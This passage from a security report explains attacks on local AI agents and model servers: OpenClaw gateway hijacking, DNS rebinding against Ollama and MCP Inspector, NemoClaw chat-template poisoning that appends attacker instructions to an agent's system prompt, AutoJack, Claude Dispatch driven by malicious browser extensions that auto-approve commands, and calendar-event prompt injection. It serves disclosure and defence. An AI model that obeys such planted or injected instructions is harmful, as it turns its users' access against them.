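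The advisory is more accurate. Neither source estimates how many people used a password, so the number of users at risk is unknown, but it was smaller than the number of OpenClaw users. Oasis Security's description is accurate for users who had a weak password.

The advisory's severity scores are also inconsistent. Under CVSS version 3, ClawJacked scores 7.5 (high), lower than the 8.8 for CVE-2026-25253 only because the attack is rated as more complex. Under version 4, it scores 5.7 (medium). The version 3 rating classes it as a network attack, while the version 4 rating classes it as a local one. The gateway's designers had the same difficulty classifying a web page that connects from 127.0.0.1.

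OpenClaw released a fix, version 2026.2.25, less than 24 hours after the report. It changed all three rules:

- The gateway checks the origin of direct browser connections, whatever type of client they claim to be.
- It counts and limits failed sign-ins from browsers, even over loopback.
- It no longer silently approves new devices that connect from a browser, except for the dashboard.

Programs outside the browser keep their privileges on loopback.

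Two gaps remained. The new origin check exempted connections forwarded by a trusted proxy, which led to the proxy sign-in flaw that OpenClaw closed in version 2026.3.11. According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-41333* (2026), until version 2026.3.31 an attacker could also get around the limit on guesses by sending fake device tokens, and keep guessing weak passwords. A web page would probably have failed the origin check first, so the second gap mainly helped attackers who could reach the gateway by other means.

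GitLab's *CVE-2026-32025* (2026) lists ClawJacked as CVE-2026-32025, but RootShell (2026), a security news site, gives Oasis Security's findings the number CVE-2026-25253. This mix-up could leave users exposed. Someone who looks up the fix for CVE-2026-25253 will find version 2026.1.29, but every version up to 2026.2.24 was vulnerable to ClawJacked.

### Whether anyone has used these attacks

The discoverers of both flaws report only their own tests. MITRE calls the work on CVE-2026-25253 an "exercise" and rates its techniques, such as the malicious link and the escape to the host, as "demonstrated" rather than "realized", the rating for techniques that attackers have used in the wild. On 3 February, five days after Ethiack published the flaw, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added an assessment to the official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026). CISA found that a proof of concept existed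 and that a successful attack would give total control, but that attackers could not readily automate it. Because the assessment came so early, it is little evidence of what happened in the following months.

However, one source, *PT-2026-5584* in the vulnerability database of the Russian security company Positive Technologies, states that "active exploitation has been observed in the wild". It doesn't name a victim, date or attacker. The claim may refer to gateways on the public internet, because the entry lists theft of cloud credentials among the damage and advises restricting outside access to the dashboard.

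The decoy OpenClaw gateway that Fogel and Cohen ran in January recorded attackers trying to list connected devices, read conversations and extract the configuration, using commands that matched real functions in the source code. Some of the attackers pretended to be the dashboard. All of them connected directly over the internet rather than through a victim's browser. The decoy couldn't have detected attacks through a browser, because those touch only the victim's own machine.

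The lack of confirmed victims is weak evidence that there were none, because the user sees nothing during either attack. The gateway also kept no record of failed guesses from localhost, and a sign-in with a stolen token looks much like the owner's. Ethiack published its complete exploit code for CVE-2026-25253, so anyone could have used it against people who hadn't updated.

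## DNS rebinding and services that listen on every address

Many local AI services don't use WebSocket, so a hostile page has to send them ordinary HTTP requests. The page can't read the replies, and its requests may have to pass a preflight check. An attacker can remove both limits with DNS rebinding, which means pointing the page's domain name at the user's computer after the page has loaded. The browser then treats a service on that computer as part of the page's site.

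### How the attack works

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names into numerical addresses. A domain's owner decides which address its name leads to and how long other computers should store that answer. The owner can choose 127.0.0.1, which sends each visitor's browser to the visitor's own machine.

Suppose a service on a laptop listens on port 8000 of 127.0.0.1 and requires no password, and an attacker owns the invented domain recipes.example.

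1. The user opens a page at recipes.example, port 8000. The browser looks up the name, and the attacker's DNS server answers with 203.0.113.7, the public address of a web server the attacker runs.
2. The browser loads the page from that server, including a script.
3. The attacker changes the DNS record to 127.0.0.1.
4. The script requests some data from recipes.example, port 8000. The browser looks up the name again, gets 127.0.0.1 and connects to the service on the laptop.

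The page's origin hasn't changed, since the host name and port are the same. The browser therefore treats the request as same-origin, sends no preflight and lets the script read the reply. Because the port is part of the origin, the attacker has to serve the page from the same port number as the target service.

Itach and Luz (2026) point out in *Drive-By Agent Hijacking* that the attacker needs no access to the victim's network or DNS servers. Doussot (2024) reports in *Technical Advisory* that rebinding can take as little as three seconds once the browser has connected to the malicious server, so the victim doesn't have to stay on the page for long. Rebinding also works in a headless browser, which runs without a window, so an agent that opens web pages by itself could presumably trigger the attack.

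Rebinding is most useful against services that require no credentials, because it doesn't give the page the user's credentials. The browser stores cookies and saved data by site, so a page from recipes.example can't read what the browser saved for localhost, even after the address changes. OpenClaw's gateway requires a token or password, and a hostile page could already reach it over WebSocket, so rebinding would have added little there.

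Encryption also hinders DNS rebinding, and Doussot recommends it for local services where possible. The browser would refuse an encrypted connection because the service has no valid certificate for recipes.example. Few local services use encryption, though, because getting browsers to accept a certificate for localhost takes extra work.

### What the Host and Origin headers reveal

Every ordinary web request includes a Host header with the name and port from the requested URL. Browsers also add an Origin header to cross-origin requests and POST requests, but usually omit it when a page sends a GET request to its own origin. A page's script can't change either header.

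The DNS lookups carry neither header. The table gives the header values for the page load, the requests that follow and, for comparison, two other requests. It omits the scheme from each origin.

| Request | Host header | Origin header | Do they match? | Is the Host a local name? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The browser loads the attacker's page | recipes.example:8000 | None | Not checked | Not checked |
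| After the change, the script reads data from the laptop | recipes.example:8000 | Usually none | Nothing to compare | No |
| After the change, the script sends data to the laptop | recipes.example:8000 | recipes.example:8000 | Yes | No |
| Without rebinding, the script sends data to 127.0.0.1 | 127.0.0.1:8000 | recipes.example:8000 | No | Yes |
| The service's own page sends data | localhost:8000 | localhost:8000 | Yes | Yes |

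A service that only checks whether the two headers match stops an ordinary cross-site request but lets a rebound one through, because both headers then contain the attacker's domain. A service that compares the Host header with a list of local names rejects the rebound request, since recipes.example isn't on the list. That check alone would accept the ordinary cross-site request in the fourth row, so a service without a password needs both checks.

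Doussot recommends that a service on port 3000 of 127.0.0.1 accept only 127.0.0.1:3000 and localhost:3000 as Host values. Some DNS servers can filter out answers that contain local addresses, but Doussot advises against relying on that as the main defence.

Accepting a request because its origin matches its host is an easy mistake. OpenClaw's later origin check, as SonicWall describes it, also accepts matching hosts, so a rebound page would pass the check, and the gateway's token or password would be the remaining obstacle.

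### Listening on 0.0.0.0 and sending to 0.0.0.0

When a server starts, it binds to an address, which means it tells the operating system which of the computer's addresses to listen on. A server bound to 127.0.0.1 accepts connections only from the same machine. A server bound to 0.0.0.0 listens on every IPv4 address the machine has, including loopback and its address on the home or office network. Unless a firewall blocks them, other people on the same Wi-Fi can connect to it directly.

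No computer has the address 0.0.0.0, but *fix(security): add authenticated reverse proxy for local Ollama* (prekshivyas, 2026) notes that on Linux and macOS a connection to it goes to loopback. A web page that sends a request to 0.0.0.0 can therefore reach a server on the visitor's machine even if that server is bound only to 127.0.0.1.

Web pages could use the address 0.0.0.0 to get around browser controls on local addresses. Oligo Security drew attention to this flaw in 2024 under the name "0.0.0.0 Day". Lumelsky (2025), in *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector*, calls it a 19-year-old flaw and blames the lack of a common standard for how browsers should handle requests to private networks. In June 2025, Lumelsky wrote that Chromium (the basis of Chrome) and Firefox still hadn't fixed it. Chrome later added a permission prompt for local connections.

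Binding a server to 127.0.0.1 instead of 0.0.0.0 prevents other devices on the network from connecting to it. By itself, this doesn't stop DNS rebinding or a web page's request to 0.0.0.0, because both come from the user's own browser.

### MCP Inspector

MCP Inspector is Anthropic's official tool for testing MCP servers. It has a web page, where a developer tries out a server's tools, and a local proxy that connects the page to the server. If the server communicates over standard input and output, the proxy also starts it, using the command and arguments that the page sends.

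Before version 0.14.1, the proxy required no authentication, so anyone who could get a request to it could make it run any command with the developer's permissions. The Inspector in effect gave an open network port to servers that otherwise have none.

Developers who follow the quickstart guide for the official Python software kit run "mcp dev", which starts the proxy in the background on port 6277. In Lumelsky's scenario, one of these developers opens a malicious page, perhaps a blog post about MCP. A script on the page sends a request to 0.0.0.0:6277, and the proxy runs the attacker's command.

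This version of the attack is cross-site request forgery, and the page doesn't need to read the reply. Lumelsky showed that the attack also works through DNS rebinding, using a domain that points to the developer's machine. Oligo also found Inspectors exposed to the public internet, which attackers could have used without going through anyone's browser.

The official record, OSV's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025), classes the flaw as missing authentication, scores it 9.4 out of 10 and lists every version up to 0.14.0 as affected. The score reflects a successful attacker's ability to run any command the developer could, but not how often the attack is possible. The proxy has to be running when the developer opens the malicious page, and Lumelsky doesn't estimate how many people were at risk.

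One researcher reported the flaw to Anthropic on 26 March 2025, Oligo reported it independently on 18 April, and the official record appeared on 13 June. Version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw by making the proxy require a session token by default, as the programming tool Jupyter Notebook does, and check the Host and Origin headers against expected values.

Either change would have stopped Lumelsky's page, which lacked the token and came from the wrong site. The token also keeps out non-browser programs, which can forge the headers. Lumelsky contrasts these changes with the approach of open-source projects that keep the insecure default and add a warning to the documentation. The Inspector's documentation had advised running it only on trusted networks such as localhost, but a developer who followed that advice was still vulnerable.

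Some projects install their own copy of Inspector in addition to the machine-wide installation, so developers can easily miss one when they update. Lumelsky recommends upgrading every copy.

### Ollama's Host check

Ollama is a popular program for running AI models on one's own hardware. It accepts requests from other programs on port 11434 and requires no authentication.

Doussot, who worked at the security company NCC Group, used DNS rebinding against Ollama in 2024. One of Ollama's functions built a new model from files on the disk without checking that a file offered as a model add-on really was one. Another function uploaded a model to a registry, which could be a server the attacker chose. A web page could call the first function and then the second to steal any file that Ollama had permission to read.

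Ollama's developers fixed the flaw (CVE-2024-28224) in the code on 8 March 2024, the day Doussot reported it, and released the fix six days later in version 0.1.29.

Itach and Luz describe the two checks that protected Ollama by the time they studied it. The first compares the Origin header with a list of allowed sites, but also lets through requests that have no Origin header or whose Origin matches the Host. The second is the one that stops DNS rebinding. It rejects any request whose Host isn't a recognised local name, such as localhost, the machine's own name or a name ending in .local or .internal.

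But Ollama skips the Host check if it is bound to anything other than a loopback address. A plausible reason is that someone who opens Ollama to a network may give the machine any name, so a fixed list of local names would reject legitimate users. The exception removes the protection against rebinding from the most exposed servers, and the owner may not realise that changing a network setting has turned off a security check.

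### NemoClaw: a sandboxed agent with an open model server

NVIDIA's NemoClaw, released in March 2026, runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox called OpenShell, which restricts the agent's access to files, the network and other processes. The model can also run locally, on an Ollama server that NemoClaw sets up outside the sandbox.

OpenShell runs the agent in a Docker container, from which it can't reach the host's loopback address. NemoClaw started Ollama on 0.0.0.0 so that the agent could connect to it. The installer then told the user that it was using Ollama on "localhost:11434", which was true but left out that Ollama was also listening on every other address.

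That setting switched off Ollama's Host check. Itach and Luz then used DNS rebinding as described above, with a page served from port 11434. The remaining check compared the Origin header with the Host header. Both contained the attacker's domain, so Ollama accepted the request. Anyone on the same local network could connect to Ollama directly, without the web page.

From there, the page could use all of Ollama's functions. It could read the machine's name, the list of installed models and their system prompts. It could also run prompts on the victim's graphics processor, delete models, or change the model the agent relied on. Itach and Luz published the attack on 25 August 2026, and the flaw's identifier is CVE-2026-65105.

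Doussot had already used DNS rebinding against Ollama more than two years before SiliconANGLE published *Nvidia NemoClaw flaw let attackers poison the model* (2026). In that article, Randolph Barr of Cequence Security says that DNS rebinding is old but that aiming it at an unauthenticated local model server is new. Itach and Luz added a way to control an agent through its model server. They also found that another company's installer had disabled the protection Ollama had built since Doussot's attack.

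### Why a changed chat template persists

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a model receives before the user's messages. Ollama can store one with a model, so an attacker who controls Ollama might plant instructions there. Itach and Luz found that this works if the user chats with Ollama directly but fails with OpenClaw. OpenClaw sends its own system prompt with each request, and Ollama uses it instead of the stored one.

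They changed the model's chat template instead. An agent sends Ollama a list of messages, each labelled as coming from the system, the user or the model, but the model takes in a single piece of text. The chat template is a small program, stored with the model, that turns the list into that text and marks where each message begins and who it is from.

With a poisoned template, a request goes like this:

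1. OpenClaw sends its system prompt and the user's question.
2. Ollama sets aside any system prompt stored with the model, because the request contains one.
3. Ollama runs the template on the messages. The template writes out OpenClaw's system prompt in full and adds the attacker's sentence to the end of it.
4. The model receives the two as a single system message and has no way to tell that they have different authors.

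The attacker can fetch the model's original template and insert a sentence into it, leaving everything else, including the agent's tools, working as before. OpenClaw can't override the added sentence, because Ollama applies the template after OpenClaw has sent everything. Starting a new conversation doesn't help either, because Ollama uses the model's template every time. The added sentence also applies to any other program on the machine that uses that model.

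In the demonstration, Itach and Luz gave the agent a simple prompt, opened the malicious page in a browser, and repeated the prompt. The second answer contained the marker specified in the planted instruction. They also list more harmful instructions, such as writing vulnerable code, not mentioning security problems or sending files to an outside address. They don't report testing these, and a model might not follow them as reliably as a request to add a marker. The sandbox would still limit what the agent could do to the laptop, but the agent would keep whatever access its owner had given it to code repositories and other services.

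The researchers read the original template through Ollama's own interface, and an owner can read the current one the same way and compare it with a clean copy. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) recommends keeping known-good templates for this purpose. Luz therefore went too far in telling SiliconANGLE that the change sits "one layer beneath anything a guardrail or an operator can see". Still, nothing in normal use would prompt anyone to look, because the model's name, size and listed capabilities stay the same.

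NVIDIA's severity score for the flaw, 8.1 (high), leaves out the tampering. The breakdown in stack.watch's *NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) lists the effect on confidentiality and availability as high but the effect on integrity as "none", even though a lasting change to the instructions a model receives is an effect on integrity. A high integrity rating would have raised the score to 8.8. The breakdown also assumes an attacker on an adjacent network and a victim who does nothing, which fits a stranger on the same Wi-Fi better than a malicious web page.

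### The fix on each platform

NemoClaw contributors knew about the problem months before the disclosure. On 31 March 2026, about two weeks after NemoClaw's release, fdzdev warned that the setting exposed Ollama to the local network and to DNS rebinding (*fix(security): bind Ollama to localhost instead of 0.0.0.0*, 2026). On 15 April, prekshivyas proposed the design that NVIDIA's documentation now describes for Linux and macOS.

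In that design, Ollama listens only on 127.0.0.1, which turns its Host check back on. A separate proxy listens on 0.0.0.0, port 11435, and forwards only requests that include a random 24-byte token, which is too long to guess. OpenShell adds the token to the agent's requests as they leave the sandbox, so the agent never sees it. Anyone who could reach Ollama before can still reach the proxy, but they can't do much without the token.

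It's unclear exactly which Linux versions were vulnerable. eSecurity Planet reports that NVIDIA lists versions up to and including 0.0.25 as affected, but also associates the fix with version 0.0.25. NVIDIA's *Use a Local Inference Server* for version 0.0.18 already describes the loopback setting and the proxy. eSecurity Planet dates the fix to 25 August, the day NVIDIA disclosed the flaw, but it must be older, because NVIDIA had reached version 0.0.106 by 10 August. Linux users who had kept NemoClaw up to date were probably safe well before they heard about the attack.

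The fix took longer on Windows, where NemoClaw runs in the Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL), which lets Linux programs run on Windows, and can use an Ollama server on the Windows side. According to NVIDIA's guide for version 0.0.34, the installer still set that server to listen on 0.0.0.0, with no proxy in front of it. Itach and Luz attacked this same combination, but version 0.0.34 is later than any version NVIDIA lists as affected, and the official record covers only NemoClaw for Linux.

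NVIDIA has since changed this too. According to NVIDIA's *Set Up Ollama*, the installer now sets the Windows server to listen on 127.0.0.1, and containers reach it through Docker Desktop. NemoClaw first sends the server a request with an untrusted Host value and uses the server only if Ollama refuses the request. Testing the protection directly is better than trusting a configuration setting. However, the Windows server still requires no token, so the Host check matters more there than on Linux, where the proxy sits between Ollama and the network.

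NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 0.0.121 state that Windows setup restores the user's previous network setting if something goes wrong. If an earlier version of NemoClaw had set Ollama to 0.0.0.0, a failed installation would presumably restore that address. NemoClaw would then refuse to use the server, but Ollama could keep listening.

Later releases closed some smaller gaps. Since version 0.0.106, the proxy has by default refused to forward requests to an Ollama server that listens beyond loopback. Early versions let anyone list the installed models without a token, so that containers could check whether the server was running. Listing them now requires the token. NVIDIA also rewrote its examples for other model servers that lack authentication, so that those servers now run on loopback behind the same kind of proxy.

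None of these changes would repair a model that an attacker had already altered. The poisoned template is stored with the model, so it would remain after a NemoClaw update until the owner restored the original template or replaced the model.

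## When a trusted agent acts for the attacker

ClawJacked and the attack on NemoClaw both began when a server accepted a connection it should have refused. An attacker can also control the requests sent by a program that the server has good reason to accept, such as the user's own agent or signed-in browser. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy.

### Hardy's compiler

The term comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. Hardy, an operating-system designer, tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

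Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, in a system directory called SYSX. Users could name a file where the compiler should write debugging information. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and stored them in a file in SYSX. So that it could write to this file, the operating system let it write to any file in SYSX.

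The company's billing records were in SYSX too. A user learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write its debugging information there. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which opened the file because the compiler's licence allowed it. The debugging information overwrote the billing records.

According to Hardy, the compiler failed because it had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence, and had no way to keep them apart. It should have used the licence only for the statistics and the user's authority for the debugging information. But the operating system checked only whether the compiler could open the file, so the licence covered both. A local agent with full system privileges has a great deal of ambient authority, which is power that a program has merely because of what it is or which account it runs under, and that it can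 use without naming it for each action.

Hardy rejects the obvious fix of having the compiler refuse suspicious file names, because some users might have a legitimate reason to write to SYSX and because the billing file wasn't the only sensitive file there. Someone would have had to update the compiler for each new sensitive file. The system's developers instead let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use. This solved the problem with the billing file, but some of their other programs needed more than two authorities, and not all of those authorities concerned files.

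Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that identify a file and carry permission to use it. Under this design, a user gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A user who is not allowed to write to the billing file has no such capability to give.

### Stolen credentials and missing checks

The attack on OpenClaw's dashboard (CVE-2026-25253) used a stolen token, and the owner could have ended the attacker's access by replacing it. ClawJacked relied on a false claim about the type of client, which a stricter check would have exposed.

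A confused deputy is the program it claims to be but is acting for someone else, so the attack requires no stolen secret or false claim. A stricter identity check would only confirm that the caller is genuine. Tymshare's operating system correctly identified the compiler, but it also needed to check whose request the compiler was carrying out and whether that person was allowed to make it.

This is harder to establish with an agent because it turns loosely worded text from several sources into actions, whereas Hardy's compiler received a file name from one user at a time. Real attacks also tend to exploit both a confused deputy and ordinary missing checks, as one on a Microsoft tool did in 2026.

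### AutoJack: from a web page to a program on the developer's computer

AutoGen is a framework from Microsoft Research for building systems of several AI agents. AutoGen Studio is a web interface for trying out such systems, and it runs on the developer's own computer. Microsoft's documentation, *AutoGen Studio*, describes it as a research prototype and tells developers to build their own authentication and other security features for anything they deploy.

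In June 2026, Microsoft published an attack on AutoGen Studio under the name AutoJack. Its researchers used AutoGen to build a small agent that summarises web pages, and ran it on the same computer as AutoGen Studio. The attack goes as follows:

1. The agent opens the attacker's page in a headless browser.
2. A script on the page opens a WebSocket connection to AutoGen Studio on localhost.
3. The connection request tells AutoGen Studio which program to start.
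4. AutoGen Studio starts it under the developer's account.

The program in the demonstration was Calculator, a customary harmless stand-in. An attacker could have chosen any command the developer was able to run.

The attacker first has to get the agent to open the page. A user might ask for a summary of it, or the agent might follow a link in a comment on a news site or obey a prompt injection in something it read earlier. The browser then runs the script as the page loads, whatever the model does. Even a model that ignored every prompt injection could therefore have triggered AutoJack by summarising the attacker's page. Microsoft acknowledges that its filter for prompt injections might catch the step that leads the agent to the page but can't intercept the script.

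### Three weaknesses and two fixes

Microsoft attributes the attack to three weaknesses in the endpoint through which AutoGen Studio's interface starts MCP servers.

- The endpoint had a list of permitted origins that contained only localhost and 127.0.0.1. According to Microsoft, a page opened by a local agent satisfied it.
- The endpoint required no authentication. AutoGen Studio can ask users to sign in, for example through GitHub, but the code that enforces this skipped the MCP addresses. The developers had intended the endpoint to do its own check, because WebSocket connections need different handling from ordinary requests, but it never did.
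- The endpoint started whatever program the request named. AutoGen Studio had a reason to accept a command, since it has to start MCP servers that communicate over standard input and output, but it didn't check that the program was one.

The second weakness was the most misleading for users because turning on sign-in protected AutoGen Studio's ordinary web requests but not the endpoint that could start programs. A year earlier, MCP Inspector's proxy had the same two faults. It required no login and accepted a command from the caller.

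On 11 March 2026, the maintainers removed the command from the WebSocket request and put the MCP addresses behind the normal sign-in check. A client now sends the command in a separate request. AutoGen Studio stores it under a random, single-use identifier, and the WebSocket connection can only refer to that identifier.

The identifier works a little like one of Hardy's capabilities, because it both picks out a stored command and lets whoever has it start that command. This only helps if strangers can't store commands, which the sign-in check is meant to prevent. But AutoGen Studio also has a mode with no authentication. In that mode, a hostile page would probably still fail, because it would have to read the identifier from a reply that the browser should withhold. A program outside the browser doesn't face that restriction, so it could presumably store a command and start it.

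Neither change limits which programs AutoGen Studio will start. Microsoft recommends that other developers set such a limit and run the browsing agent under a separate account or in a container or virtual machine. It also advises listening only on loopback and blocking outside traffic to AutoGen Studio's port, but this would not have stopped AutoJack.

### The doubtful origin check

Microsoft's account of the first weakness is hard to reconcile with how browsers work. Its researchers accept that if a developer opens a hostile site in an ordinary tab, the browser names that site in the Origin header and the list blocks it. But they say the same page gets through when an agent's browser opens it, because anything the agent loads "inherits the localhost identity".

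A headless browser normally sends the same Origin header as one with a window. The explanation seems to confuse the page's origin with the connection's network address, which is local in both cases. The Hacker News (2026) repeats the explanation in its report on AutoJack.

The demonstration evidently worked, but Microsoft doesn't give the Origin header that its test page sent. AutoGen Studio may never have applied its list of permitted origins to WebSocket connections. The part of the endpoint's code that Microsoft prints contains no origin check, and in many web frameworks such a list covers only ordinary requests. Alternatively, the test page may have come from localhost. Microsoft calls the demonstration a "controlled local proof of concept", though the page has an outside address in its write-up.

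Who was at risk depends on whether AutoGen Studio applied its origin list. If it didn't, a developer could have triggered the attack by opening the page in their own browser, with no agent involved, and AutoJack would be ordinary cross-site WebSocket hijacking. If it did, an attack from a page on a real outside website should have failed. Until someone publishes the header, the statement that an agent's browser defeats an origin list is best treated as Microsoft's claim.

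Microsoft's position is stronger for agents that can run code, because an attacker who got such an agent to run a suitable program could forge the header and get past the list. Unlike the attack in the demonstration, this one would require the model to comply.

### Whether anyone could download the vulnerable version

Microsoft also says the vulnerable endpoint was "never included" in a release on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public repository from which most people install Python software. It checked the current stable release, version 0.4.2.2, and found no MCP endpoint.

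Reporters at The Hacker News downloaded two pre-release versions from the same index, 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2, and found the endpoint in both. The endpoint took the command from the request and didn't authenticate the caller. The download-statistics site pepy.tech dates *autogenstudio* 0.4.3.dev2 to 23 July 2025, so that version had been available for more than seven months when the maintainers fixed the code.

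Microsoft's statement is therefore true of the stable release but false of PyPI as a whole. Microsoft's article is also inconsistent about which code is on PyPI. In one place, Microsoft describes the version there as containing the code that skips authentication for MCP addresses. In another, it reports that a search of version 0.4.2.2 found no mention of those addresses. Both statements could be right only if they refer to different versions.

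The difference affects few people, since Python's installer ignores pre-releases unless the user asks for one. But those who did ask were worse off than Microsoft's announcement suggested. When The Hacker News published its report, PyPI still offered both vulnerable versions and no corrected one, so these users had to get the fixed code from GitHub. Microsoft reported no attacks outside its own research.

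### How far AutoJack is a confused deputy

Microsoft calls the browsing agent a confused deputy. The label fits because the agent could reach a service on the developer's computer that an outsider couldn't, and the outsider's page used that access. AutoGen Studio was also a confused deputy, since it used the developer's permissions to start a program for the outsider.

AutoGen Studio didn't check who was connecting. The page used the agent only as a place to run, so an ordinary sign-in check would have stopped the attack. A clearer case of a trusted agent acting for an attacker would be one that used its own valid AutoGen Studio login to start a program because of instructions on a web page. The new sign-in check wouldn't prevent this, because the agent would pass it. This risk is the better reason for Microsoft's advice to keep a browsing agent's identity separate from the developer's.

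### Claude Dispatch: from a browser extension to the desktop

Claude Desktop's Dispatch feature lets people send tasks from their phone to the agent on their computer, which carries them out using their files, applications and connected services. In *ThisBash Escape*, published by Forever Security on 4 November 2026, Weizman showed that a browser extension could also give the agent tasks.

Dispatch accepted instructions from the phone and also from an ordinary signed-in session on claude.ai, the website where people chat with Claude, although the site had no visible link to the feature. A browser extension that can run scripts on claude.ai can do what the user does there, so it could open Dispatch and send the desktop agent messages that appeared to come from the user.

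The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) lists several conditions for the attack. The user must be signed in to both claude.ai and Claude Desktop and must have turned on Dispatch. The computer must be awake with the application open. The extension needs permission to run scripts on claude.ai, but it doesn't have to start out malicious, because an attacker could take over a legitimate extension through a compromised update or a security flaw.

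In Weizman's test, a script on the claude.ai page prompted Claude to install a software package. Claude did not install it immediately but eventually did, and the package opened Calculator. With Claude's permissions on the computer, a different package could have stolen files or installed a back door.

Claude Desktop asks for approval before it takes actions such as running a command. However, the requests appeared on the page that the extension controlled, and the script clicked the button to allow them. According to Anthropic's documentation, Dispatch treats a request as denied if it gets no answer within ten minutes. This helps when the user is away from the screen, but not when a script answers immediately.

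None of this required the browser or the website to malfunction. The extension stayed within its browser permissions, and the session belonged to the real user. Claude Desktop had the authority to run commands and used it for someone who didn't, so this case fits Hardy's definition more closely than AutoJack does. Hardy's fix is also harder to apply here. The compiler had two sources of authority that the system could have separated, whereas Claude Desktop received the user's and the extension's instructions through the same signed-in account.

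### A second computer

Dispatch connects devices, so the browser and the desktop agent can be on different machines. Weizman describes a person who uses a personal Claude account both on a work laptop and at home. A malicious extension in the home browser could then run commands on the laptop, with access to the employer's source code and cloud credentials.

Forever Security tested the attack only with the browser and Claude Desktop on one computer, so the second-computer case is undemonstrated, though plausible given what Dispatch is built to do. The company says it has seen personal accounts with cross-device Dispatch enabled on its customers' work computers, but it doesn't say how many, and it reports no real attacks. It sells endpoint security, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

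If the case works as described, the employer may have little chance of noticing the cause. The extension is on a computer the company doesn't manage, and nobody connects to the laptop from outside. Claude Desktop receives a task through Anthropic's service, as it would if the employee had sent it.

### Anthropic's response and the status of Dispatch

Forever Security reported the flaw on 14 May 2026. According to the researchers, Anthropic accepted the report as valid five days later but closed it as a duplicate of a problem it had already found internally. On 13 October, Anthropic told them it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of that month.

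Anthropic's public pages don't confirm that this has happened. At the end of October, Anthropic's *Assign tasks from anywhere in Claude Cowork* said Dispatch was closed to new users but existing users could keep using it "for now". In early December, Anthropic's documentation still explained how to start a Dispatch task and had no retirement notice. Closing Dispatch to new users limits how many people are at risk but doesn't protect existing users. The researchers said in early November that the flaw was still exploitable.

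Weizman argues that retiring Dispatch wouldn't solve the underlying problem. Two other features, Claude Code Remote Control and Claude Cowork sessions, also let a website direct an agent on the user's computer. Weizman says extensions can carry out the same attack through them, but has promised details in a later article and hasn't yet published a test.

### Similar flaws in browser agents

Browser agents have had the same problem. Because of a flaw known as ClaudeBleed, Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome accepted messages from any script running on the trusted site without checking who had put it there. LayerX used this to make Claude share a private file from Google Drive, send an email and copy source code from a private GitHub repository. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) explains that the extension can't reliably distinguish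 a user's request from one a malicious script makes in the user's name.

Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* that malicious extensions could manipulate the AI agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, as well as Anthropic's Claude. The damage in these cases begins in the browser and the user's online accounts, whereas Dispatch extended it to the operating system.

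### What a signed-in session proves

Weizman's central claim is that a signed-in web session isn't, by itself, evidence that the user authorised a command on their machine. The session shows only that someone signed in to the account in that browser at some point.

This is plainly true of sessions on every website, and websites accept them anyway because nobody would put up with signing in again for each click. The claim is interesting only if running a command on a computer requires better evidence than, say, opening an email.

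One reply is that the feature is meant to allow remote control. Anthropic's *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026) presented Dispatch as a way to assign desktop tasks from a phone. Any such service has to accept something as proof that a command comes from the user, usually a signed-in session. Besides, a malicious extension with access to every site can do serious harm even without Dispatch, because it can already read the user's webmail and act in their accounts.

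This reply is weakest for Dispatch, because its users had agreed to control their computer from a phone. The help page lists the desktop and mobile apps as requirements and warns that instructions from the phone can cause real actions on the computer. It tells users to trust every app and service in the chain, but a user who followed that advice would have had no reason to think of their browser extensions. Anthropic could have refused Dispatch instructions sent from the website without limiting the feature it had advertised.

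The reply is stronger for features that people are meant to control from a website, because the user agreed to accept commands from the browser. It still doesn't justify treating the extension's existing powers as equivalent to control of the computer. A desktop agent that carries out the extension's commands gives it abilities that the browser's sandbox would block, possibly on another machine.

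Anthropic could reasonably require confirmation from somewhere the extension can't reach. Banks often do this by asking customers who have already signed in to the website to approve a transfer on their phone. A claude.ai session could be enough to read a conversation or draft a task, while a command on the computer would wait for approval in the desktop or mobile app. Dispatch already notifies the user's phone when Claude needs their approval, so the necessary channel exists.

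Asking the user to register a trusted browser would achieve much less, because the malicious extension runs inside that browser. A confirmation button on the web page has the same problem. TechRadar reports that researchers at Manifold Security got Claude's Chrome extension to start predefined tasks by simulating a user's click on claude.ai. Anthropic could make such clicks harder to fake, but Weizman found that an extension could also reach Dispatch through its programming interface, which may not require a click.

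Requiring confirmation on another device would be somewhat inconvenient. A person using a borrowed computer without their phone couldn't start a command on their home computer, and someone running long tasks might have to approve many steps. That inconvenience seems justified for actions such as installing software, but probably not for every file the agent reads.

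## Calendar invitations and other content read as commands

In Weizman's attack on Dispatch, a browser extension had to get into the user's claude.ai session before it could give Claude a task. An attacker who sends a calendar invitation needs neither access to that session nor a connection to the victim's computer. The invitation goes to the victim's calendar provider and the agent fetches it from there, so there is no incoming connection for a firewall or an origin check to block.

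The attacker needs a place where outsiders can write text that the agent will read. A calendar suits this well because sending an invitation usually requires only the victim's email address. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) explain in *Invitation Is All You Need!* that Google Calendar can be set to add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user has responded to the email. They expect most people to keep the default, and they point out that a spouse, boss or colleague is already a known sender.

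Email filters may not help either. *Quarantined, but still on your calendar* (Zorz, 2026) reports a sharp rise in malicious invitations, some of which stay on the calendar after a filter quarantines the email.

### LayerX's calendar event

On 9 February 2026, the browser-security company LayerX published an attack on a computer with Claude Desktop, the Google Calendar connector and Desktop Commander, an extension that runs commands. It goes as follows:

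1. The user's calendar contains an event called "Task Management". Its text gives two instructions, to download some code from an online repository and to run the build file that comes with it.
2. The user asks Claude to check the latest events "and then take care of it for me".
3. Claude calls the calendar connector, which returns the text of the event.
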